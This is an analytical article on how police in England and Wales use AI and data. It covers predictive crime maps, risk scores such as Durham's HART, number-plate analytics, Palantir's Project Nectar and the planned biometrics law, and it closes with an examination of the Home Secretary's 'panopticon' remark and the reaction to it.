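In January, police leaders said in *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* that their National Data and Analytics Office was looking for gaps, inconsistencies and potential bias that AI could amplify. RUSI warned that selectively recorded or incomplete data can "poison" a model, and wanted the Home Office to redesign its crime recording guidance with later analysis in mind. Ministers also want to cut the time officers spend on recording. The two aims can conflict, because an analyst correcting a map may need details that officers saw as needless form-filling.

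### What the trials of hotspot policing found

Hotspot policing, which concentrates patrols on a few streets or blocks with a lot of crime, has unusually good evidence behind it. In 2019, Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which showed a noteworthy fall in crime. Crime didn't usually move to neighbouring streets, where it was more likely to fall than rise.

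A police force can use a spreadsheet to find the streets with the most crime, so the case for spending money on AI depends on whether it predicts crime better than an analyst would. The evidence is mixed. George Mohler and colleagues tested a forecasting algorithm in Los Angeles and Kent. In 2015 they reported that it had predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts using their normal methods, and that patrols based on it in Los Angeles were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, the company that sold the software. The research organisation RAND evaluated a separate trial of predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no statistically significant reduction in crime. Kent Police stopped using PredPol's software in 2018 after about five years because it had found it hard to show that the forecasts reduced crime.

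Researchers also disagree about bias. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a version of PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The simulated patrols would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although surveys suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Jeffrey Brantingham, another PredPol founder, and colleagues replied with data from the real trial in Los Angeles. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm's map and days when they followed an analyst's.

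Both results can be right because Lum and Isaac used drug crime, while the Los Angeles trial concerned burglary and car crime. Recorded drug crime depends heavily on where officers look. The trial also compared software with human analysts who worked from the same police records. It found that the algorithm didn't make arrests noticeably more unequal than they already were, which is reassuring, but they may have been unfair to begin with. A crime map for England and Wales that starts with knife crime would use data that depends partly on where officers look. Victims and hospitals report stabbings, but officers find many knives by searching people, so the Home Office should keep knife possession out of the score or count it separately.

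### Risk scores in Durham and the West Midlands

Durham Constabulary developed the best-known British tool for scoring suspects, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It sorted people in custody into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending over the next two years. Officers used the result to help decide who could join a rehabilitation scheme instead of facing prosecution. People at moderate risk were eligible, so someone given the wrong score could lose a chance to avoid court.

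The developers trained HART on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It combined 509 decision trees, each of which used a series of yes-or-no questions about the suspect to produce one vote for a category. Most of its 34 inputs concerned past offending, but others included age, sex and postcode. Using postcodes could create the same feedback loop as a crime map, because people from heavily patrolled areas are more likely to have a record.

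When the developers tested HART on suspects from 2013, it put 62.8% of them in the right category. They had deliberately designed it to overestimate risk more readily than underestimate it. That is sensible if the main fear is releasing a dangerous person, but it means that the people HART gets wrong are more likely to be judged too harshly. Durham stopped using HART in 2020, partly because of the work needed to keep it up to date.

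The National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project led by West Midlands Police, had worse results. Its model was meant to predict who would commit their first violent offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. The developers put its accuracy at up to 75% until they found an error in how they had prepared the training data. Wired reported in August 2020 that the corrected accuracy was 14 to 19% for the West Midlands and 9 to 18% for West Yorkshire. No force had used the model in operations by then, and West Midlands Police's ethics committee opposed continuing with it in that form. Few people outside the project would have learned of the error if the committee had not published its discussions.

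Newer models would probably beat both tools on the same data, but any model is less useful when the crime is rare. Statewatch revealed in 2025 that the Ministry of Justice had researched whether data could help to identify people at risk of committing homicide. The ministry said the project was for research only. England and Wales have roughly 500 homicides a year and about 50 million adults, so the average adult has about a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone in a given year. If a model picked out 10,000 people who were each 100 times as likely as average to kill, about ten of them would kill someone that year and the other 9,990 wouldn't. Offering all 10,000 help with addiction or housing might be worthwhile, but watching or searching them all would be very hard to justify.

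Even an accurate score helps only if police use it well. Chicago's police kept a list of 426 people whom a model considered most likely to be involved in a shooting. RAND researchers found in 2016 that being on the list did not change a person's chance of being shot, but made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city had intended the list for prevention, but officers seem to have used it mainly as a list of suspects.

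### The number-plate tool

Police in three regions have been using AI to look for drug dealers in records of car journeys. The records come from automatic number plate recognition (ANPR), a network of roadside and vehicle-mounted cameras. Police have long used ANPR to look for cars they already know about. *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*, by Wilding and Hymas, describes an app called "find and profile", which looks for cars nobody has reported by searching for journeys typical of county lines, the trade in which city gangs supply drugs to smaller towns. The London company Faculty helped build the app.

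*NPCC ANPR Analytics Tool* (2026), the official Contracts Finder notice of Faculty's latest contract, describes what is very probably the same app under a newer name. An analyst exports records from the national system and uploads them. The software picks out vehicles of interest and unusual patterns, and the analyst turns the results into an intelligence pack for local officers, who may then stop and search a car.

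The north-west's regional organised crime unit, which serves several forces, first tried the tool in 2022. Units in Yorkshire and the Humber and in the South East joined in 2024. According to the notice, the expansion followed "significant increases" in the success rate of county lines searches. The notice doesn't give the rate before or after.

That rate depends mostly on how often the software flags innocent drivers. Suppose an analyst uploads the records of 200,000 cars, of which 100 are carrying drugs, and the software finds 80 of those. If it also flags 1% of the other cars, that adds about 2,000, and only one flagged car in 26 is carrying drugs. If it flags 0.1% of the others, more than one in four is. The analyst can then discard obvious mistakes, such as a nurse who drives to a seaside town three nights a week. Police could settle much of the argument by publishing how many cars the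 tool flagged, how many of those cars officers stopped, and how many of the stopped cars had drugs in them.

A flag shouldn't be enough for a search. Officers can stop any driver to check documents, but to search a car for drugs they need reasonable grounds for suspicion, and an unusual route would be weak grounds on its own. But an officer who has read an intelligence pack may interpret a nervous driver or an untidy car as confirmation.

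The records also contain errors. In an assessment of number-plate data sharing, the Metropolitan Police (2025) warned that an uncorrected misread can bring an innocent owner under suspicion, and that this has led to intrusive checks or even arrest. The cameras record more than 100 million vehicle locations a day, so even a 1% error rate would mean more than a million misreads daily. Most misreads are harmless because they match nothing. A tool that looks for unusual journeys is more vulnerable, since a misread can make a car appear to have been somewhere it never went. Criminals also swap or copy plates, which can make an innocent person's car appear to have made many more journeys than it did.

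Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch fears "mission creep", because police first justified ANPR as a counter-terrorism measure and now use it to enforce driving rules. Xavier L'Hoiry, a Sheffield University researcher who has studied ANPR, told Wilding and Hymas that most people would accept targeted surveillance of criminals but that indiscriminate use was alarming. Chris Todd, the chief constable who chairs the police chiefs' data and analytics board, called the project a small, exploratory test with its own ethics panel. He said it used a very small subset of the records and wasn't connected to the national system. The Home Office also said the test was small and had strong data protection.

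The project may collect millions of number plates, according to a data protection assessment by the police chiefs, but these would still be a small part of the ANPR network's records. The critics are right that police are already considering wider uses. Todd said that other crimes might follow if the pilot succeeded. The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) restrict data from the national system to law enforcement, so they wouldn't prevent police from extending the tool from drug gangs to shoplifters.

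The spending also suggests that police expected to expand their use of the tool. Faculty's previous contract, worth £578,050 according to Contracts Finder (2025), already included rolling it out to more regional units. Yet the police chiefs' assessment says the project is meant to inform "the ethical decision about the use of this technology". The latest contract, for about £527,000, runs until 31 December 2026 and is supposed to provide evidence for a decision on national adoption.

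The Home Office is separately seeking a supplier for a national automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR) application. BidSonar's *National ANPR Application and Services Procurement* (2026), a copy of the June tender, gives the value as £86 million. That is about three-quarters of the £115 million promised for police AI and automation, but the number-plate system has attracted far less attention.

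### Linking the police's data

Police have a strong case for linking their records. After the school caretaker Ian Huntley murdered two girls in Soham, Cambridgeshire, in 2002, it emerged that Humberside Police had received several earlier allegations of sexual offences against him. His pre-employment check hadn't revealed them. The inquiry that followed led to the Police National Database, which lets forces search one another's intelligence. Linked records are useful even without predictive software. If three women in three force areas have each reported the same man, a detective who sees all three reports can recognise the pattern.

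The white paper also describes how officers may have to log into several systems to find information their own force holds, and how staff have to search by hand to answer duplicate requests for data. Fixing these problems would save time even without AI.

Errors would also spread further. If software wrongly merges two people called Mohammed Khan or David Jones, every force could see one man's convictions on the other's record. In a system covering ten million people, wrongly merging 0.1% of them would give 10,000 people somebody else's history. The new service will need a quick way to correct such mistakes in every copy of the data and in any score already calculated from it.

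The service could also use data from outside police records. Statewatch's *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans* describes a "data factory" by the defence company BAE Systems that would form part of the service. One aim is to integrate data attached to the single identifier that every schoolchild is to receive. The Home Office and the police chiefs wouldn't tell Computer Weekly whether police would gain access to data on all schoolchildren. Sharing information about a child at risk can save the child's life, but frequent absences from school at 12 shouldn't raise a person's police risk score at 22. The government could publish a rule against such use at no cost.

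### Palantir and Project Nectar

Twelve of the 43 forces have used Project Nectar, a data-sharing tool from the American company Palantir. Bedfordshire Police began the project in 2023. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*, the force wanted a "single, unified view" of data, first from nine forces and eventually from the whole country. The software combines crime records with other data, such as financial information, to build profiles of individuals.

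A profile that collects facts about someone makes prediction much easier, even though it isn't itself a prediction. One early use was for Clare's Law, under which people can ask the police whether a partner has a history of abuse. This is a good use for linked data because answering such requests means searching many records quickly. Critics object to how much else the system, Nectar, can process. Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled* reports warnings that this could include highly sensitive information about victims. David Davis, the Conservative MP who had questioned Mahmood about the white paper, wanted Parliament to examine the system and its legal basis. Bedfordshire Police replied that Nectar was at a very early stage, and that the force was reviewing its data checks and setting up an ethics committee.

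The Good Law Project, which campaigns through legal action, found similar gaps in a police document on Palantir's software. The ethical review was unfinished, the police were still assessing the effect on privacy, and only "some" of the data handling met legal standards. The pilot was presumably already using real people's records, although it isn't unusual for a pilot to lack final paperwork.

The East Midlands forces tested a second version, also with Home Office money. EMSOU, the regional special operations unit that ran the pilot, said it aimed to find out whether police needed such a platform (*Police pilot advanced data platform to tackle serious and organised crime*, 2025). The unit has since decided not to take the pilot forward. Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* on 19 September that Leicestershire, Derbyshire, Lincolnshire, Northamptonshire and Nottinghamshire are ending their involvement.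 That leaves seven forces if none of the others has dropped out. The pilot could still have been worth the money, provided the unit publishes what it learned.

London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million contract between Palantir and the Met in May, and Palantir is suing. The company is still involved in the national plans. In July, Computer Weekly reported that the plans would lead to a huge increase in data sharing between forces, and that tools being developed with Palantir would process sensitive data. Much of the public argument is about the company, whose co-founder Peter Thiel has donated to Donald Trump. Switching to a British supplier would address objections to Palantir, but the police would still need rules about who may search the data and why.

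### Searching video from many cameras

Video search can help with a single case file, but it is more useful when police need to search many cameras at once. If 30 households each hand over a day of doorbell footage after a child goes missing, officers have 720 hours of video to watch. Software that finds every appearance of a child with a yellow rucksack could save her life.

The Home Office's promise covers footage that the public has submitted as evidence, so it doesn't mean police will be able to watch through people's doorbells. It is less clear what happens to the footage afterwards. A doorbell clip handed over because of a stolen parcel can also show when the neighbours leave for work and who visits them. If police keep such clips in one searchable store, an officer could later use them to track someone unconnected to the theft. The Home Office could prevent this by limiting each search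 to footage collected for the same case, with exceptions for the most serious crimes.

Forces are already buying these tools. On Stotles, a website that tracks public contracts, one notice is for software that can analyse CCTV by "descriptive factors" for at least five users. Another notice, apparently from the Met, lists video searching among the uses planned over 18 months, alongside scanning intelligence and planning for public order. For an afternoon, a distinctive coat identifies a person almost as well as their face does, and searching by clothing works when the face is hidden, though it can look less intrusive than facial recognition.

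### Amnesty's report and the police reply

Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, makes the broadest case against these methods. It found that at least 33 British police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used some form of crime prediction. Thirty-two had used it for places and 11 for people. Amnesty argued that the tools rely on records shaped by discriminatory stops and arrests, so they send police back to the same Black and poor communities, and the results are then treated as proof. It wants the government to ban predictive policing.

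In *Policing by Machine* (2019), Liberty similarly argued that an algorithm can make biased policing look neutral, and that the public and the officers using it may not understand how it produced its result.

The National Police Chiefs' Council replied to Amnesty that the public would expect forces to concentrate on the places with the most reported crime, and that hotspot patrols are a basic part of community policing. The trials support the police on this point. Amnesty's total includes ordinary hotspot mapping, tools that score individuals, and systems that forces have since dropped. A complete ban would therefore end some of the best-tested police work along with the least reliable. It might not remove the bias, because a sergeant who chooses patrols from memory relies on the same history of stops and arrests.

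But the police reply doesn't address the strongest part of Amnesty's case, which concerns predictions about individuals. A patrol in a high-crime street affects everyone there slightly and may protect them, whereas a high score affects one person, who may never learn of it and so can't correct it. The evidence from Durham, the West Midlands and Chicago gives little reason to accept that risk, except perhaps where a high score leads only to an offer of help.

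### Which tools the planned law would cover

In its consultation, the Home Office asked whether the new law should apply to all police use of "biometric technologies". Gikay agreed, provided that the rules for each technology reflected its benefits and risks. Crime maps and risk scores can be at least as intrusive as some biometrics, but most don't measure anybody's face, voice or movements. The government hasn't published a Bill, so the table gives the likeliest result of its plans so far:

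| Tool | Would the planned law cover it? |
|---|---|
| Searching video for a face | Yes |
| Searching video for a bag or jacket | Probably, since the consultation included object recognition |
| Analysing number-plate records | Unclear |
| Ranking places by past crime | Almost certainly not |
| Scoring people from police records | Almost certainly not |
| Linking national data | Only for any biometrics it contains |

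Webster, the biometrics commissioner, told Wilding and Hymas that the consultation included automatic number plate recognition (ANPR). However, a number plate identifies a car rather than a person's body, so Parliament would need to name ANPR in the Bill to be certain it was covered. Webster also wanted future oversight to give police a "safe space" to test new technology, with transparency from the start.

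Tools outside the new law would still be subject to data protection and equality law, and should appear in PoliceAI's register. But the police would not need specific permission from Parliament to score people. They could calculate from a person's records how likely he is to stab someone without following a detailed code, even though they would need to follow one to search CCTV for his red jacket. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, but allows maps that rank places. Parliament could add a similar rule to the Bill.

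## Shabana Mahmood's "panopticon" remarks

Critics of the government's plans for police AI often quote a remark Mahmood made to the former Prime Minister Tony Blair in December 2025. She told him she had wanted to use AI to achieve what Jeremy Bentham attempted with his panopticon, an 18th-century design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether anyone was watching them. She was very probably describing what she had wanted for convicted offenders in her previous job as Justice Secretary, but several reports treated the remark as her vision for the whole population, a reading her wording invited.

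### What she said

Blair interviewed her on 10 December at the Christmas party of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation he founded, which advises governments. Eaton (2025), in *Why Tony Blair is watching Shabana Mahmood*, says the conversation lasted 23 minutes but doesn't mention the panopticon. Neither does LabourList's *‘No racist is going to make me feel I don’t belong’* (2025), which quotes the conversation at length. The remark became news only in January, when The Telegraph published it. Other outlets had reported it by 19 January, a week before the white paper.

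In the passage The Telegraph quoted, Mahmood said that AI and technology could transform "the whole of the law and order space". She said that when she was "in justice", her ultimate vision for "that part of the criminal justice system" had been to use AI to do what Bentham had tried to do. She explained that this meant "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She also saw plenty of room for AI to help the government "get ahead of the criminals". Later accounts repeat these sentences but leave out Blair's question, which might have shown whom she meant by "you".

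### Offenders or everyone

Mahmood was Justice Secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, according to Scottish Legal News' *Home secretary dreams of AI-powered ‘panopticon’*. The Ministry of Justice runs the prisons and the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community, but it doesn't run the police. "That part of the criminal justice system" therefore most naturally means prisons and probation, and she spoke of her vision for it in the past tense.

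Her record in the job supports this. She opened a meeting where ministers and technology companies discussed how to monitor offenders outside prison. Ideas pitched to ministers around that time included using AI to monitor offenders' homes. On 2 September 2025, days before she moved to the Home Office, the government introduced its Sentencing Bill and published an announcement titled *Tens of thousands more to be tagged under biggest ever expansion*. Prisons had nearly run out of space, so the government wanted more offenders to serve their sentences outside, with an electronic tag.

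The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Do We Want a High-Tech Future for the Probation Service?* also interprets the remark as being about probation, and criticises it for that reason. The charity fears that ministers are turning a service that once helped people to stop offending into a "punitive-surveillance agency".

It matters which group she meant. Probation staff in England and Wales supervise roughly 240,000 people, about one in 250 of the population, and nearly all of them have criminal convictions.

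Some evidence still supports the wider reading. Mahmood was Home Secretary when she made the remark, and she introduced it with a claim about law and order as a whole. LabourList reports that, in the same conversation, she told anyone who wanted to know the direction of her policing white paper to "just look at my current track record". She was talking about her appetite for big reforms, not about surveillance, but a listener could reasonably wonder whether she would carry the panopticon idea over to the Home Office. The record doesn't support the claim that she announced a plan to watch everybody.

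### Bentham's prison

Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, got the idea from his brother Samuel, an engineer who was looking for a way to supervise workers in Russia. He described it in a series of letters in 1787 and published them in 1791. The cells form a ring several storeys high around a central lodge, where blinds hide the inspector. Each cell has a window in its outer wall and a grating on the inner side, so daylight shows the prisoner's every movement.

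Prisoners have to behave even though nobody can watch all of them at once. Suppose an inspector looks at one of 100 cells for a minute, then picks another at random. A prisoner who breaks a rule for ten minutes has about a 10% chance of being seen. If he does it every day for a month, the chance rises to 95%. If he could see the inspector, he could wait until the inspector looked away.

Bentham thought this would be cheaper and more humane than chains, filthy jails or transportation to Australia. He also recommended the design for workhouses, factories, hospitals and schools, but he still meant it for people inside a building. He wanted the public to be able to walk in and inspect the inspector too.

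Parliament passed an Act in 1794 that would have allowed such a prison, but the government never built it. A parliamentary committee rejected the scheme in 1811, mainly because Bentham planned to run the prison himself as a private contractor. UnHerd (2026) is therefore not quite right to claim that people considered the panopticon too cruel for convicts even by 19th-century standards.

Most people who dislike the word today do so, directly or indirectly, because of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he argued that prisoners who know they could be watched at any moment start to police themselves, even when no one is watching. He saw the same technique in schools, barracks, hospitals and factories. The panopticon has since become a symbol of state control, although Foucault was as interested in teachers, doctors and employers as in governments.

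Bentham and Foucault describe much the same mechanism, but Bentham saw it as a way to reform people and Foucault as a way to make them obedient. Mahmood used the word "panopticon" with approval, as Bentham did, but many of her critics had learned it from Foucault. Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence, Crime And Prisons*, a hostile commentary from New Zealand, concedes that a generous reader might give her the benefit of the doubt if she had Bentham the reformer in mind.

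### How well the comparison fits

| System | Whom it watches | Do they know? | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's prison | Prisoners | Yes, but not at which moments | Whatever the inspector writes down |
| GPS tag | Tagged offenders | Yes | All their movements |
| Live facial recognition van | Everyone who passes | Yes, if they notice the signs | Alerts; it deletes other people's faces |
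| Number-plate cameras | Every car that passes | Often not | Each sighting |

The GPS tag is the closest match to the panopticon. The wearer knows that somebody may check where he is, and he can't take the tag off without setting off an alarm. Bentham's design relied on uncertainty because guards couldn't watch everyone at once. A tag doesn't need that uncertainty and removes almost all of it, because it records every movement and software can check each one against a list of forbidden streets. Since 2021, staff in parts of England and Wales have compared the movements of tagged burglars and thieves with the times and places of reported crimes.

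A facial recognition van is not much like Bentham's panopticon. Shoppers can walk away from it, and the police keep no record of people who don't match the watchlist. The fixed cameras in Croydon are somewhat closer, since any deterrent effect probably depended on people thinking the cameras were always on. Protesters who stay at home because they can't find out who is on a watchlist are also reacting to uncertainty, as Bentham's prisoners would have.

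Unlike a panopticon, searches of number-plate records and stored video don't need anybody to feel watched, and a drug dealer who has forgotten about the cameras is easier to catch. The Critic's *Big Sister is watching you?* suggests a better word, "panspectron", which the writer Manuel DeLanda coined in 1991 for systems that collect data on everyone and search it later for the people of interest. Such a system is a more realistic worry about police AI than a watchtower, because it needs no guard and nobody has to decide in advance whom to watch.

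Nobody in the debate has paid much attention to the public visitors Bentham planned to admit to his panopticon. The nearest equivalent in the government's plan is PoliceAI's promised public register of tools.

### The reaction

The clearest objections in Parliament came on 20 January, when the House of Lords debated a Conservative amendment that would have stopped the police from demanding to see a digital identity card. Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Baroness Fox, who belongs to no party, read out the quotation, called it "rather chilling" and asked the minister for reassurance about surveillance in general. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer who used to run Liberty, said she had assumed it was fake news when she saw it on social media. She wanted a promise that the government did not intend to build a total surveillance state. The Liberal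 Democrat Baroness Brinton worried that police searches of driving licence photographs would put most law-abiding people in a permanent digital line-up.

Fox and Chakrabarti had asked about surveillance by any means. Lord Katz, answering for the government, said that the new digital ID "will not be used for mass surveillance of the population" and that data protection law requires the police to use personal data only when necessary and proportionate. He didn't mention Mahmood's remark. Scottish Legal News reported him as saying that the government had no plan for mass surveillance, but his assurance about mass surveillance covered only the digital ID.

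Commentators were harsher, and some changed the meaning as they repeated the words:

- McCaffrey (2026), in *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals*, correctly applied the phrase to offenders, but made it an aim of the coming white paper.
- UnHerd wrote that Mahmood wanted to keep an eye on criminals "and by extension the general public". The extension is UnHerd's.
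- Naked Capitalism's *UK Home Secretary's Surprisingly Candid Admission About Real Reason for AI Surveillance* (2026) called the remark an admission of the government's ultimate goal, and complained that hardly any mainstream newspapers had covered it.
- Cook, in *Britain's Big Brother state is already here*, moved it to a speech in January in which she had supposedly set out an ambition for an all-seeing state.

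Common Weal's *Labour, Blair, and the Return of the Panopticon* makes a more careful argument. The Scottish think tank accepts that Mahmood wasn't outlining a policy, but objects to what the metaphor reveals about how she thinks. That criticism applies even if she meant only offenders, because a minister who admires constant observation in one setting may be slow to see what is wrong with it in another. Still, one metaphor at a party is weak evidence of how anyone will govern, and the rules she puts before Parliament will be a much better guide.

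Liberty and Big Brother Watch don't seem to have issued statements about the phrase, although both were campaigning against the technology. Mahmood doesn't seem to have explained or withdrawn it either. She could have answered much of the criticism by saying she had meant people serving sentences.

### Blair's part in it

Blair's institute has campaigned for digital ID for years, which helps to explain why critics connected the remark with identity cards. Kritik Bakış's *The Future Surveillance Dystopia* goes further, claiming that Mahmood set out her panopticon to Blair and "received his stamp of approval". Blair did praise her that evening, but for her radical style and the political philosophy behind her immigration reforms, as Maddox reports in *Tony Blair gives Shabana Mahmood stamp of approval amid Labour leadership speculation*.

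Blair is enthusiastic about AI in government. *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (Harding, 2026) quotes his warning that politicians who fail to adapt will suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage". That warning supports using AI in intelligence work but doesn't settle how far police should go in watching the public. Hosting the conversation doesn't commit the institute to Mahmood's answer either.

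### Whether it changed anything

The remark had no visible effect on policing policy. Six weeks later, on 26 January, the government announced its 40 extra facial recognition vans. The same day, Mahmood promised MPs "robust safeguards" for AI and facial recognition, and said the National Police Service would set high standards for the use of data, "with a high degree of transparency" (both answers are on the parliamentary website Beyond the Vote). In July, a minister told the Lords that the police reform Bill would keep the use of facial recognition "lawful, proportionate and responsible", according to Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* (2026).

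By November the Home Office was promising facial recognition that was "intelligence led and proportionate". The backlash against Mahmood's "panopticon" remarks probably didn't cause this apparent retreat, because the government had opened its consultation on the new rules six days before she spoke to Blair. She was also talking about tagged offenders, not the general public. A court has already decided that a tagged offender should lose some freedom, whereas the police need a reason to scan a shopper's face.

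One policing idea does come close to her description. Sir Andy Marsh's V1000 plan, which McCaffrey describes, would use AI to identify and pursue the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. It builds on a Metropolitan Police programme that had led to charges against 193 people for 2,395 offences by November 2025. There is a strong case for watching such men closely, but Marsh also pointed to the difficulty of prosecuting them successfully, so some of the 1,000 may never have been convicted. The plan would therefore need the limits that a criminal sentence normally has, such as a fixed end date and a way to appeal.

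The Ministry of Justice has continued to build something much closer to what Mahmood described. In *World-first crackdown to restrict offenders' freedom and give it back to victims*, Alex Norris, a later Justice Secretary, set out plans to confine dangerous offenders to tightly controlled areas. GPS tags can track them around the clock, and probation officers can send those who break the rules back to prison. Victims benefit because they can go to the shops without fear of meeting their abuser.

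Pandian (2026), in *The UK’s Sentencing Act Leaves the Door Open for Big Tech*, objects that ministers are handing a new system of punishment to private technology companies. How serious this is depends partly on who gets the tags. Being tracked at home gives people more freedom if they would otherwise be in prison, but less if they would otherwise have had a weekly appointment with a probation officer.
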